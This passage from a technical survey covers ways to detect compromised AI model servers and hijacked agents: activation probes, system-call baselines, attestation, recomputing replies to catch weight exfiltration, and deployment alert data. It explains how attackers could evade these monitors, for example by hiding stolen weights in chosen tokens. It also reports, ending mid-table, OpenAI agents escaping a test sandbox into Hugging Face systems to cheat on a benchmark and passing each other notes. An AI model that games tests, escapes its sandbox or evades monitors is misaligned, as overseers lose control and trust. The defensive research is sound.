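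None of these probes measures harm. A model that prints a phrase the attacker asked for has followed the injection, but may have damaged nothing. If it asks to send a file and a network rule blocks the connection, the theft fails. Harm can also occur without a planted instruction, for example when an agent pays a convincing fake invoice. Gupta and Tembey cite WAInjectBench, a benchmark of attacks on web agents, in which existing detectors did much worse when the attack contained no explicit instruction.

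### Access, updates and blind spots

Customers who rent a model normally can't read its activations or attention weights, so Wang and colleagues expect model providers to be MindGuard's main users. Those customers would depend on the provider to run the detector and pass on its alerts.

A probe is also trained for a particular model. Abdelnabi and colleagues did not test whether their probes still work after the model is trained further. They suggest using a second, unchanging model for detection, but it may not react to an injection the same way as the agent's model. Retraining a probe need not take long, since one trained on 5% of their data scored 0.9986. A compliance probe also needs new labels, because updating the model can change which injections it follows.

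An operator may have to choose a different method for a new model. In Gupta and Tembey's tests, the exposure probe had the highest overall AUROC of the five methods on Qwen (0.836) and the lowest on Gemma (0.683).

Probes also miss code hijacks that happen outside the model, such as a tool package stealing credentials. An attacker running code inside the model server could falsify the readings, because the same process computes the activations and supplies them to the probe.

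## Watching the model server's process and files

A monitor outside the model server's process is harder for an intruder to fool than one that relies on the server's own readings. A baseline of normal behavior is also easier to establish for a model server than for an agent, because a model server needs little from the operating system.

### From start-up to reply

When a server such as vLLM starts, it reads its settings, loads its software libraries, finds the GPUs and copies the model's weights into their memory. After that, it mostly repeats the same cycle of receiving a prompt, running the model and returning a reply, perhaps adding a line to a log each time. If the model is spread over several machines, those machines also exchange data.

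Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, measured how narrow part of this behaviour is. They ran 600 models they had generated and about 1,000 from the sharing site Hugging Face, using PyTorch, Keras and TensorFlow. They compiled lists of permitted actions from the system calls, covering loading a model and running it on an input (inference). The five lists had between 4 and 21 entries each, with only 27 different entries in total. They checked every entry by hand to ensure a malicious model couldn't abuse it.

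The lists are short partly because a new model uses functions its framework already provides, so one list can cover thousands of models. Inference is also mostly matrix arithmetic, which makes no system calls.

A live server would need longer lists. Digregorio and colleagues started recording only after importing libraries and preparing the hardware, and their models didn't serve users over a network. An operator would have to add client connections, logs and the other machines in the cluster, but could learn most of these from a test run. Servers that accept links to images or videos are harder to cover because users choose some of the addresses the server contacts.

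### Signals of a hijacked server

Zhang and colleagues list signs of tampering with a deployed model, including debugger attachment, writes to the weights and changed paths. The other signals in the table follow from how a model server normally works.

| Signal | Why it is suspicious | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| A new child process, especially a shell | Answering a prompt rarely requires another program, but an intruder usually wants one | Compiling GPU code, or restarting a failed worker |
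| A connection to a new address | Stolen data and remote commands need a route | Downloading a model, or adding a machine to the cluster |
| A debugger attaching to the server | It can read and change weights and settings in memory | An engineer investigating a fault |
| A write to the weights file | Serving only requires reading it | A planned update |
| A changed model or library path | The server may load another model or the attacker's code | A new release |
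| An unplanned reload | Altered files and paths often take effect only at a restart | A crash, or automatic scaling |

On Linux, debuggers attach to a process through the system call `ptrace`. In one scenario from Zhang and colleagues, an attacker with full control of a container uses a debugging tool to change the system prompt in memory, so that the agent favours a tool that sends data out. This attack does not change the weights file.

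Paths often come from environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. `MODEL_PATH`, for example, may hold the location of the server's model. `LD_PRELOAD` makes Linux load a chosen library before the others, so its functions can replace theirs. An attacker could use `LD_PRELOAD` to change how the server handles prompts or replies without modifying the weights.

The change can also happen on another machine. Many servers use a label such as `latest` to fetch their model from a central store called a registry. If an attacker puts a different model behind that label, the server loads it at the next restart even though its own settings are unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend an alert whenever anyone other than the authorised release system changes the registry. They also suggest measuring how much each update changes the weights and looking for unusually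 large changes, though a legitimate update may also change them a lot.

Most of the harmless causes are planned, so an operator can compare each signal with the record of releases and maintenance. A new weights file is probably fine if it appears during a scheduled release, but it deserves attention if the record has no matching entry. This check fails if the attacker controls the account that makes releases.

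Zhang and colleagues report no detection experiments in their position paper. They also exclude flaws in ordinary software, which are among the most likely ways for an attacker to get into a server.

### How attackers could get in

Several security advisories for vLLM describe such flaws. OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes one that let code from a model's repository run as the server started, even if the operator had not allowed the model to bring its own code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2010* (2026) covers the same flaw and credits bugbunny.ai with reporting it. In the US National Vulnerability Database, NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) describes a similar flaw, through which a malicious model on Hugging Face could run code on servers with any vLLM version before 0.22.0.

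Other flaws affected servers that were already running. GCVE's *GHSA-4R2X-XPJR-7CVV* (2026) describes one that let a request to a video model run commands on the machine, with no login required in the default installation. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* (2026) describes another that let hostile data crash the server and possibly run code in it. AXION, a security research team, found that flaw and reported it to the developers before publication.

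A connection from a known machine isn't always safe either. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026) describes a flaw in vLLM that affected models spread over several hosts. An attacker who controlled the main host could use it to take over the others, but it affected only an older engine that vLLM had already switched off by default. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026) describes another flaw, which developers fixed by restricting a network socket to the private interface the operator had configured. A server's baseline should therefore also include the addresses on which it accepts connections.

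The finders named in these entries reported the flaws to the developers. That is good for vLLM's users, but it doesn't show whether a monitor would have noticed an attack. The flaws do suggest that monitoring has to begin before the model loads, even though the server's normal behaviour varies most during start-up. It also has to continue afterwards, because requests can be hostile too.

### The attacks on Ray clusters

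Ray is an open-source framework that distributes AI work across many machines. Its job interface runs the code it receives, and on many clusters it accepts jobs from anyone who can reach it. Ray's maintainers say this is intended and that Ray should run in a strictly controlled network. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, records the ShadowRay campaign, in which attackers used exposed Ray servers to steal computing power and expose sensitive data.

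Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe a second campaign, which their company, Oligo, identified in early November 2025. Oligo sells runtime monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its researchers returned to Ray after noticing that some customers used it, though the campaign affected none of those customers. They studied exposed clusters across the internet and found the attackers' commands in the job histories of compromised ones. They don't describe any victim's own monitor detecting the attack. Some evidence suggested the campaign had been active since September 2024, more than a year before Oligo identified it.

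A monitor would have had plenty to detect. The attackers' jobs opened shells, one of which stayed connected for 22 hours, and downloaded cryptocurrency-mining software. A scheduled task fetched new instructions every 15 minutes. The attackers also took database passwords and could reach companies' private models.

The attackers disguised much of this activity by naming malicious processes after kernel workers and system services and by running the miners' traffic over encrypted connections on port 443, as ordinary web traffic does. Some scripts took only 60% of the available processors to avoid attention, although other clusters ran at nearly full capacity. On one machine, Ray's dashboard showed no GPU use while 23.9 GB of GPU memory was in use.

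A rule based on process names, port numbers or high load could miss all of this. A list of permitted destinations and a record of which process started which would each have a better chance of catching it. The GPU example also shows why it is useful to compare the framework's own figures with hardware readings.

A strict ban on new processes may not be practical on Ray, however, because Ray is built to run submitted code. A cluster that accepts research jobs from a whole company has a baseline almost as broad as a general-purpose agent's, while a cluster that serves a single model can have a much narrower baseline. Checking the weights file wouldn't reveal a miner on either cluster, since mining doesn't change the model.

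### Checking what the machine loaded

A cryptographic hash turns a file into a short fingerprint. Changing even one byte changes the fingerprint, and finding another file with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing the model file's hash, computed with the common SHA-256 algorithm, with a trusted value before loading the model. They also want operators to verify the file's signature and confirm that the file came from a known build.

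A matching hash shows that the file is the same as the reference copy, but not that the reference copy is safe. If the publisher planted a backdoor before calculating the hash, the compromised model will still match. The check must also cover the file the server loads. If an attacker has changed the path, or swaps the file after the check but before the server loads it, the server will load a file that wasn't checked.

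Measured boot extends this approach to the software that starts the machine. Before each component runs, the one before it calculates its hash and adds it to a protected register, usually in a security chip. If *R* is the register's value and *m* is the hash of the next component, the update is

new *R* = H(*R* ‖ *m*),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two values. Software can add to the register but can't choose its value. If someone alters the operating system's kernel, the final value will therefore differ from the expected one.

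In attestation, the hardware signs such measurements with a protected key and sends them to a verifier on another machine. The verifier includes a fresh random number in its request, so nobody can answer with an old report. A processor's report doesn't automatically cover the GPU, which has its own firmware and memory. Some data-centre GPUs can sign their own reports, and an operator who wants to verify the whole server needs both the processor's report and the GPU's.

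An operator can also withhold the model until the machine passes attestation. *Parma* (2023) demonstrates this with Triton, NVIDIA's inference server, on a processor that isolates the server's memory. The model is kept in encrypted storage, and a helper container gets the key only after attestation succeeds, then makes the files available to the unmodified Triton server. The storage layer also checks the integrity of the data. The experiment measured how much this slowed inference but didn't test whether it would detect an attack.

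All of these checks establish what the machine loaded. They reveal much less about what has happened since:

| Event | Hash of the weights file | Attestation at start-up | Process monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the weights before start-up | Differs | Differs if it covers the weights | May record the write |
| Someone adds a library that alters replies | Matches | Differs if it covers libraries and settings | May record the changed path |
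| A request exploits a flaw in the approved server software | Matches | Matches | May record a shell or new connection |
| A debugger changes the weights in memory | Matches | Matches | May record the debugger attaching |

The third row is easy to overlook. Attestation can prove that a server loaded an approved version of vLLM even if that version has a known flaw. If the server then runs for 30 days, the start-up report provides no evidence about an attack on day 10. Repeating the attestation helps only if it takes new measurements of the running system, as MITRE's draft framework proposes to do every minute. The framework's checks on the kernel and new processes could still miss a change to the weights in memory. Detecting that change requires checking the weights themselves or the model's outputs.

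### How well detection works

There appears to be no published detection rate for attacks on a live model server. The closest measurements come from tests that load suspicious model files in isolation. Such files can be dangerous because some formats, including Python's widely used pickle, can contain code that runs when a program loads the file.

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) tests such files with a system called ModelShield. It loads each model in a separate process, gives it a made-up input where necessary and uses eBPF to record the system calls. It also tags the threads that load or run the model to separate their activity from background work. A classifier then compares the calls with 195 attack patterns. One pattern requires a process to read a private key, connect to an outside address and send data over that connection, so reading the key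 alone raises no alarm.

On a public test set, ModelShield flagged 47 of the 84 malicious files and none of the 252 benign ones. Five of the missed files needed software packages that weren't installed, and ModelShield flagged all five once the packages were added. Of the remaining 32 files, 23 ran without doing anything ModelShield classes as harmful, and 16 of those only printed text. Four targeted Windows, four were broken or incomplete, and one contained no attack. ModelShield therefore detected every attack that visibly harmed the test machine, though its designers decided what counted as harm. They acknowledge that an attack waiting for a particular input or date could do nothing harmful in the test and act later on a live server.

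They also scanned 145,000 newly uploaded models and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. One was presented as a language model that needed about 300 MB of weights, but its weights file was 10.2 kB. When loaded, it started a shell and connected to the attacker's server. Users had downloaded it 108 times in three days. Of the 41 models, 22 acted during loading and 19 only when the model ran, so a monitor that stopped after start-up would have missed nearly half.

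To estimate how many attacks ModelShield had missed, Ali and Case ran four other scanners on 10,000 of the models. These scanners look for suspicious code without running it. They flagged 565 models, but only eight turned out to be malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of those. Of the three it missed, two crashed before their code ran, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing further.

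Digregorio and colleagues took the opposite approach and flagged every action missing from their short lists. They report no missed attacks and no false alarms in tests on 77,974 models from Hugging Face, 31 demonstration attacks and 334 models from an earlier study. They counted only attempts to compromise the host machine as attacks. These results support their claim that loading and inference are predictable, at least in a controlled run.

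Fitting the baseline to the wrong kind of model can eliminate this advantage. Ali and Case also tested DynaHug, which learns normal system calls from benign models. The version they used, trained on text-generation models, flagged all 336 files in the public test set, including the benign ones.

A live server differs from these tests because it handles many requests at once, and an attack may arrive in one of them instead of in the model file. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) comes closer to these conditions by introducing faults into a running language-model service. An overloaded processor clearly affected performance, but problems with memory management and the supervision of worker processes were harder to diagnose from standard system metrics. The results don't provide a detection rate for attacks either, because the tests only introduced faults.

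The older experiments on print and file-transfer servers showed that a program with a narrow, repetitive job can have a compact baseline of normal behavior, and that injected code often departs from it. *Ensemble of Random and Isolation Forests for Graph-Based Intrusion Detection in Containers* (2023) applies a related idea to cloud servers, using system calls to check that each container is running the application its operator expects. The same methods would probably detect a shell on a dedicated model server.

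The print-server detector raised about one false alarm per 100 jobs. At the same rate per request, a model server handling a million requests would produce 10,000 false alarms each day. The true rate could be far lower because the server repeats a simpler cycle, but someone would have to measure it.

Monitoring system calls may not reveal every compromise. Altered weights may leave the calls unchanged, and an attacker could hide stolen weights in the server's ordinary replies without starting a new process or opening a new connection. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) addresses this kind of theft by checking whether the approved model would plausibly have produced the outputs.

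## Checking the model's computation

System calls may not reveal altered weights, because the kernel does not record the arithmetic inside a GPU. An intruder could also answer with a smaller or retrained model, or let the right model run and then edit its reply. Ordinary faults can be just as hard to notice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug at Anthropic that kept its servers from choosing the most likely next token. Some English prompts got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and the bug went undetected for weeks.

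### Rerunning a sample of replies

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes checking a model server's computation from its outputs. A gateway in front of the server logs every request and reply, along with the model version and the seed that determines the server's random choices. A separate verification server picks some of these records at random, reruns the requests on a trusted copy of the model, and tests whether that model could have produced the logged replies.

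The verifier feeds the request and the logged reply into the model as one long input. In a single prefill pass, the model computes which token it would have favoured at every position, given the text up to that point. If the verifier generated its own reply and wrote "the cat sat beside" where the server had written "the cat sat on", every later word would have a different context and the comparison would be meaningless. Prefill typically processes three to ten times as many tokens per second as generation. If a check takes a fifth as much compute as generating the reply, rechecking 5% of replies adds about 1% to the total compute.

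The sample can be small if the attacker tampers often. When 1% of replies carry a hidden message, a random sample of 460 replies has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. An attacker who alters only one reply in a million will probably go undetected, as will one who can predict which replies the verifier will pick.

### Why an exact match is too strict

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so two untampered runs of the same prompt can produce different text. Using the same random seed for both runs removes most of this variation, but not all. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum can affect the total. A machine that keeps three digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. On a model server, this order depends on the GPU, the software and how many requests the server is handling. The resulting rounding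 differences can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied.

Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which the same software ran one prompt 1,000 times through the model Qwen3-235B and produced 80 different replies, even though it always chose the top-scoring token rather than picking at random. The amount of variation depends heavily on the setting. In an experiment from *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, 1,000 replies from OpenAI's 4o-mini with the same prompt and seed branched at about 5% of positions, compared with 0.2% for Llama 3.1 8B on a local machine.

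### Scoring a token

For each possible next token, the model computes a logit, a raw score that is higher for likelier tokens. vLLM adds random noise to each logit and chooses the token with the highest total. A setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how much the noise counts. Since the seed determines the noise, the verifier can generate the same noise again. Karvonen and colleagues then score the logged token by how far it falls short of the verifier's choice:

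δ = (logit + *T* × noise of the verifier's token) − (logit + *T* × noise of the logged token).

The table gives imaginary values for the next token after "The weather today is", with *T* = 1.

| Token | Verifier's logit | Noise from the seed | Total | δ if the server chose this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 5.0 | 0.10 | 5.10 | 0.40 |
| warm | 4.6 | 0.90 | 5.50 | 0 |
| cold | 3.9 | 1.58 | 5.48 | 0.02 |
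| purple | −2.0 | 0.40 | −1.60 | 7.10 |

The verifier would choose "warm". If the log contains "cold", a rounding error of a few hundredths could explain the difference, whereas "purple" points to a fault or tampering. "Sunny" is the model's most likely word, so a check based only on probabilities would accept it, but an honest server should not have chosen it with this seed.

A single token rarely shows whether a server has been tampered with, so Karvonen and colleagues cap extreme values and average the scores over many tokens. For example, an honest 300-token reply with six mismatches, each with a δ of 0.02, has an average of 6 × 0.02 / 300, or 0.0004. A reply of the same length from a tampered server, with 15 mismatches of 0.3 each, has an average of 0.015. The verifier sets its threshold using replies from servers known to be honest, and flags a batch only if the average is too high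 for rounding errors to explain.

The method was tested on three models with up to 30 billion parameters. When the server ran the model as specified, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the test distinguished the proper model from a copy whose weights were compressed to 4 bits each, with an AUROC above 0.999 at low false-positive rates. Compressing only the model's working memory of the conversation, a subtler change, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

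The test's sensitivity depends on which honest servers are used to calibrate it. Karvonen and colleagues first calibrated the threshold for Qwen3-30B-A3B on several GPU types and configurations. With that threshold, the basic test could not reliably detect a server using a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. When the verifier had the same hardware and software as the server, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. An operator with a mixed fleet may therefore need a separate threshold for each type of machine.

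The seed also makes the test harder to evade. Karvonen and colleagues compared the seed-based test with a simpler one based on the average probability that the trusted model gives to the logged tokens. They adjusted the temperature of a compressed model until this average matched the proper model's. The simpler test then performed near chance, while the seed-based test still detected the compressed model.

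### How much an attacker could still leak

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* applies the same idea to an attacker who controls the model server and has an accomplice outside. The attacker hides pieces of the weights in the wording of ordinary replies, and the accomplice collects the replies and decodes the pieces. In the weather example, the attacker could send one bit by choosing "warm" for 0 or "cold" for 1, because the verifier would accept either. In general, a position with *n* acceptable tokens can carry at most log₂ *n* bits. Without any check, the attacker could use the model's whole vocabulary and send about 17 bits per token.

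The detector estimates the probability that small errors in the logits would have caused the logged token to be selected. It treats a token that fails this test as suspicious if it is among the model's top-ranked tokens, for example the top eight, and as dangerous if it ranks lower. The researchers ran 500 real chat prompts, with replies of up to 500 tokens, through four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. They counted the tokens the detector would have accepted at each position and used the counts to calculate the most data an attacker could have sent, but didn't stage a theft.

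For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the attacker kept less than 0.5% of the original capacity. If a server sends out 1,000 GB a day, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The protection is much weaker on a busier system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) assumes a remaining capacity of 0.1 bits per token on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. That cluster could leak 1 TB in under three days. This worst case assumes that every GPU runs at full load and the attacker controls every reply, but it shows that the slowdown alone doesn't guarantee enough time to respond.

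The exfiltration paper's per-token false-positive rate is unclear. The abstract gives it as below 10⁻² (1%), but the introduction gives 10⁻²% (0.01%). At 1%, a 500-token reply would contain about five false flags. At 0.01%, only about one such reply in 20 would contain any. The paper leaves it to the operator to decide how to combine flags into an alarm, because an attacker might concentrate on one user's replies or spread the theft over thousands of users.

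The bound holds only if the attacker can't interfere with several other parts of the system:

- The log has to record every message exactly as it left the building. An attacker who can omit a reply, or log an honest one and send another, escapes the check altogether.
- The verification server has to run its code faithfully. The paper suggests separate hardware, a separate team and very little network access, which also matters because this server holds a copy of the weights.
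- The attacker must not choose the seeds. Otherwise the attacker could try seed after seed until the unaltered model happened to produce a reply containing the secret message, and the verifier would find nothing wrong.
- There must be no other way to send data out, such as varying the time between replies.

The verifier also needs its own copy of the developer's instructions to the model. If an intruder changes those instructions in the server's memory and the verifier accepts the changed version, the reply will match the verifier's recomputation. Neither team tested speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a server by having a small model draft tokens for the large one. The verifier would have to reproduce that process too.

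### Exact reproduction and proofs

Some of this uncertainty would disappear if servers produced identical numbers every time. vLLM and SGLang, another popular server, both offer modes meant to keep a request's results from depending on the other requests processed with it. *Vosti* (2026) tested these modes under a wider range of conditions, and both still produced mismatched logits. One condition was whether the model had written the text token by token or read it in a single pass. A verifier that relies on prefill compares these two cases, so requiring an exact match would still cause false alarms.

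Reproducible computation has also been slow. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing reproducible modes take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as a normal server. Its own system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long in tests with Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and it let a separate training program reproduce the server's token probabilities bit for bit. If that works for a verifier too, the attacker would lose most of the room to hide that rounding errors now provide. Operators with different kinds of GPU would probably still need a statistical test.

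Recomputation requires the weights, the full request and the seed, so it suits a company checking its own servers. Customers of a closed model have only the replies. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey, found just one method of verifying a provider's model that customers can run alone. The method compares samples of replies from the service and from a reference copy of the model. In one evaluation, it detected a typical alteration about 77% of the time. Without a reference copy, customers can only check whether the service has changed since their last sample.

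How well such tests work can also depend on the model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that a simple text classifier perfectly separated a 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from the original. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the classifier's AUROC was 0.53, barely better than guessing.

Providers who cooperate can offer stronger evidence. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider records the activations that pass between blocks of the model's layers, and the customer picks a block and recomputes it inside protected hardware. A dishonest provider might serve a cheaper model and use the real one only to answer checks. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) prevents this by making the provider commit to a record of the model's internal features before it learns what the customer will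 check.

A cryptographic proof could remove the need to share anything secret. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes proofs that a reply came from a particular set of weights, without revealing the weights. One proof took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. The default settings also allow a provider to skip just under half of the computation. These limits make the method poorly suited, for now, to catching an intruder who alters a few tokens in a busy service.

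### Two monitors for small devices

In *Michscan*, Paul and Zuzak (2025) measure a small chip's power consumption to try to detect tampering without rerunning the model. A processor's power consumption depends on the numbers it is handling, so changed weights should produce a different power trace. The owner first records a trace while the device runs the genuine model in a safe place, and stores it as a template. The monitor later measures how closely new traces correlate with the template.

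Noise makes this difficult. In a preliminary test, the researchers had to average 150 traces before they could see a difference between a genuine and a poisoned model. Michscan needs five runs because it uses a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks trusted and new measurements together and checks whether the new ones cluster at one end. For example, if nothing had changed, the chance that five new values would all rank below 100 trusted ones is about one in 97 million.

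Paul and Zuzak tested Michscan on four small models running on a microcontroller with an ARM Cortex-M4 processor. They altered the models with hidden triggers, retraining on bad data, and faults injected into memory. Across 1,600 test cases, Michscan detected every altered model and raised no false alarms. Even if all 1,600 cases had involved an unaltered model, the absence of false alarms would be compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 0.2%.

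The second monitor, *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026), is a small circuit that tracks eight numbers in each inference of an image classifier. Two describe the input image, three describe activations inside the network, and three describe the model's confidence in its answer. For each class of image, the monitor learns a normal range for every number from clean examples. It raises a flag if any number falls outside its range.

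Altered weights affect one inference after another, so TERMon also accumulates flags over time. Suppose flags occur independently, in 1% of a genuine model's inferences and 40% of a damaged model's. An alarm that requires at least three flags in ten inferences would go off in about 83% of ten-inference windows for the damaged model and in roughly one in 9,000 for the genuine model.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, TERMon reliably detected weight changes that reduced accuracy. It flagged harmless changes at about the same rate as clean inferences. At a 1% false-positive rate, it missed most unfamiliar images and most images altered to fool the model. Such an image may affect only one inference, so the monitor has no later flags to accumulate. Sateesan and Dushku assume that the attacker can't tamper with the monitor's inputs and doesn't design images to evade it.

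Neither result applies directly to a large model server. Michscan is designed for a chip that runs one application and whose owner can attach a sensor to its power supply. A server handles a changing mix of prompts across several GPUs, which affects its power use, and Paul and Zuzak note that cloud customers have no access to power traces. TERMon's normal ranges depend on the model having ten possible answers and receiving a consistent kind of input. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens and may write a poem for one user and a program for the next. Ranges wide enough to cover all that work could also include the effects of tampering.

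### Bit flips and changed weights

Attackers can change a model's weights without replacing a file or attaching a debugger. Rapid, repeated access to one part of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring cells from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Sateesan and Dushku cite research in which a few well-chosen flips severely reduced a model's accuracy. The effect depends on which bit flips. For a weight of 0.5 in the standard 32-bit format, flipping the last bit changes the value by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

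Researchers have produced such flips in both GPU memory and ordinary computer memory. Many data-centre GPUs have error-correcting memory, which repairs isolated flips. This memory does not protect against an intruder who writes new weights through the normal interface, because it then stores correction data that matches the new values.

An operator can check for both kinds of change by hashing blocks of weights in GPU memory and comparing the results with reference values. Servers often rearrange or compress weights when they load them, so the hash of the model file may not be a suitable reference. The reference values have to come from a trusted server that loaded the model in the same way. A complete check takes time, because a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each occupies 140 GB. If the compromised server performs the check itself, it can hash a clean copy and answer requests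 with the altered one.

Sateesan and Dushku point out that checks of this kind react to every flip, including harmless ones, and that restoring a model may take a lot of resources on a satellite or remote sensor. On a server that may be under attack, even a flip that seems harmless matters, because a changed weight may do nothing until a prompt contains a secret phrase. Until then, the model's behaviour would look normal. Recomputation can also miss the change. If the verifier rechecks 1% of replies and the attacker uses the phrase once, the altered reply has a 99% chance of escaping detection. A hash of the weights can reveal the change even if nobody has used the phrase.

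### Correct output from a hijacked agent

Even a perfect check of the computation wouldn't detect most decision hijacks. If an instruction planted in a document leads the model to call the mail tool, the verifier's trusted copy receives the same instruction and is likely to produce the same call. Every token matches, so the reply passes. An activation probe might detect the instruction, but recomputation tests only whether the model responded to its input as it normally would.

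Some of the research on verification acknowledges this limit. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* excludes cases where a model gives away its own weights as "intended behavior". Song's proofs cover how the model handles a tool's output, but not whether that output is true.

A match can still help an investigator, because it means that someone is unlikely to have inserted the tool call on the server. The investigator can then examine the text the model read. Since the verifier has the whole request, the investigator could rerun it without the document to see whether the model is still likely to make the call. If it isn't, the document probably prompted the action, though the result would be the same if the user had asked the agent to follow the document's instructions.

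## What deployments and incidents show

In October 2026 Snowflake, which sells a cloud data platform, published a count of its decisions on whether alerts about its own staff's agents were attacks, mistakes or ordinary work. Someone has to read each alert to make these decisions, because sessions in a working company aren't labeled in advance as they are in a benchmark.

### Alerts at Snowflake

Snowflake's detector reads an agent's messages, tool calls and results in order. A small language model screens each session, and a larger one examines those it flags, using extra context such as the user's role and permissions. If a model fails or returns garbled output, the system records a failure instead of counting the session as harmless, so operators can tell a broken detector from a lack of suspicious activity.

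Reviewers went through 610 flagged sessions and reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision was therefore 3.4%, and would rise to 8.0% if every open case proved real. Reviewers read about 27 harmless sessions for each confirmed one. The precision formula gives ratios like this when real cases are rare. Most false alarms came from work that resembles an attack, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. The detector's confidence was a poor indicator of which alerts were real.

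These figures are weak evidence about hijacks, which Snowflake doesn't report as a separate category. Snowflake designed the detector mainly to catch users who direct an agent to do harm, and the confirmed cases also include agents that went beyond what the user had asked. The number of cases the detector missed is unknown because the reviewers looked only at sessions it had flagged. Snowflake declines to present the results as production accuracy.

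According to a different version of the post, Snowflake runs the detector on about 18,000 records of agent activity a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most about 36. The false-positive rate therefore can't be much above 0.2%, which is far lower than the trace detectors' rates on benchmarks. But so few alerts could also mean that the detector misses attacks.

That version also reports two trials. In the first, the detector processed about 6,000 sessions from staff who attack the company's systems to test them. It found risky activity by all of them but raised no alerts after accounting for what their tests allowed. In the second, it processed about 12,000 records from ordinary engineers and flagged three people. In the one real case, an agent had terminated a process for all users of a shared workspace. The other two engineers were doing development work that looked like a network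 scan.

Giving a monitor context about permissions removes many false alarms. It could also make it harder to detect an attacker who hijacks a security tester's agent, because the agent's hostile actions might be ones the tester is allowed to take.

### What vendors claim about baselines

Companies that sell monitoring disagree about whether a learned baseline can work for agents. Magallon (2026) wrote *Agentic AI Tooling* for Sysdig, which sells detection rules for Falco. He says traditional baselines don't work for agents because an agent may take different steps each time it does the same task. He recommends rules against actions that are suspicious in any context, a tight sandbox whose limits serve as the baseline, and a log of tool calls.

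Magallon's sample rule raises a critical alert when an agent's container reads SSH keys or cloud credentials. He says such rules are reliable however much the agent's behaviour varies, but on Sophos customers' machines, coding agents set off credential-theft rules more often than any other kind. The sample rule covers only containers with "ai-agent" in their image name, so it would miss an agent that a developer runs directly on a laptop. Magallon offers it as an illustration, and Sysdig sells the maintained version.

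ARMO, which sells security software for Kubernetes, published two posts on 1 April 2026 that appear to contradict each other. *How to Detect Prompt Injection in Production AI Agent Workloads* (Rozen, 2026) argues for a separate baseline for each agent. The monitor would spend days or weeks learning which tools, network addresses, programs, files and identities the agent normally uses. *Detecting Intent Drift in AI Agents With Runtime Behavioral Data* (Ben Naim, 2026) calls behavioural baselines a "category error" for agents.

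Ben Naim's first reason is that a monitor may not have time to learn a baseline. Kubernetes runs containers in units called pods, which it replaces whenever the operator releases new software or the load changes. If a baseline takes 24 hours to learn and the average pod lasts four hours, the monitor never finishes learning. His second reason is that every step of a hijack may look normal. In his invented example, a support agent usually reads a table of tickets and posts summaries to an internal dashboard. After a prompt injection, it reads a table of customers' personal data and posts the contents to an outside address. A monitor that scores "database read" and "outgoing post" separately would flag neither.

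The two posts are more alike than they sound, because Ben Naim's remedy is still a baseline, though one that covers a longer period in more detail. It attaches the record of past behaviour to the Deployment, the lasting definition from which Kubernetes creates pods, so that a new pod inherits weeks of history. The monitor can then report that no pod of this Deployment has ever read the customer table or contacted that address.

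Rozen and Ben Naim differ over new releases. Rozen treats a change in behaviour as less suspicious when it coincides with an update, which would reduce false alarms at a company that updates its agents every day. Ben Naim warns that a compromised model may arrive in such an update. An operator who followed Rozen's rule could therefore dismiss the artefact tampering that the monitor should catch.

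All three writers have products to sell, and their advice fits different agents. A support agent with a fixed set of tables could have a useful baseline even if its pods last only four hours. For a general-purpose coding agent, Snowflake's 561 harmless alerts support Magallon's doubts about using unusual behaviour as a signal. They are also evidence against his confidence in rules, because so much of the harmless work used the same techniques as an attack.

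### Who noticed the Hugging Face breach, and when

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into production systems at Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. No outsider had hijacked them. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agent was trying to cheat in the test. The case therefore provides no detection rate for hijacks, but it documents, with dates, how long defenders took to notice agents acting far outside their task.

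Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. Times are in UTC.

| Date | What the agents did | Who noticed, and what followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Left each other notes on a shared package server and reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team observed some of this |
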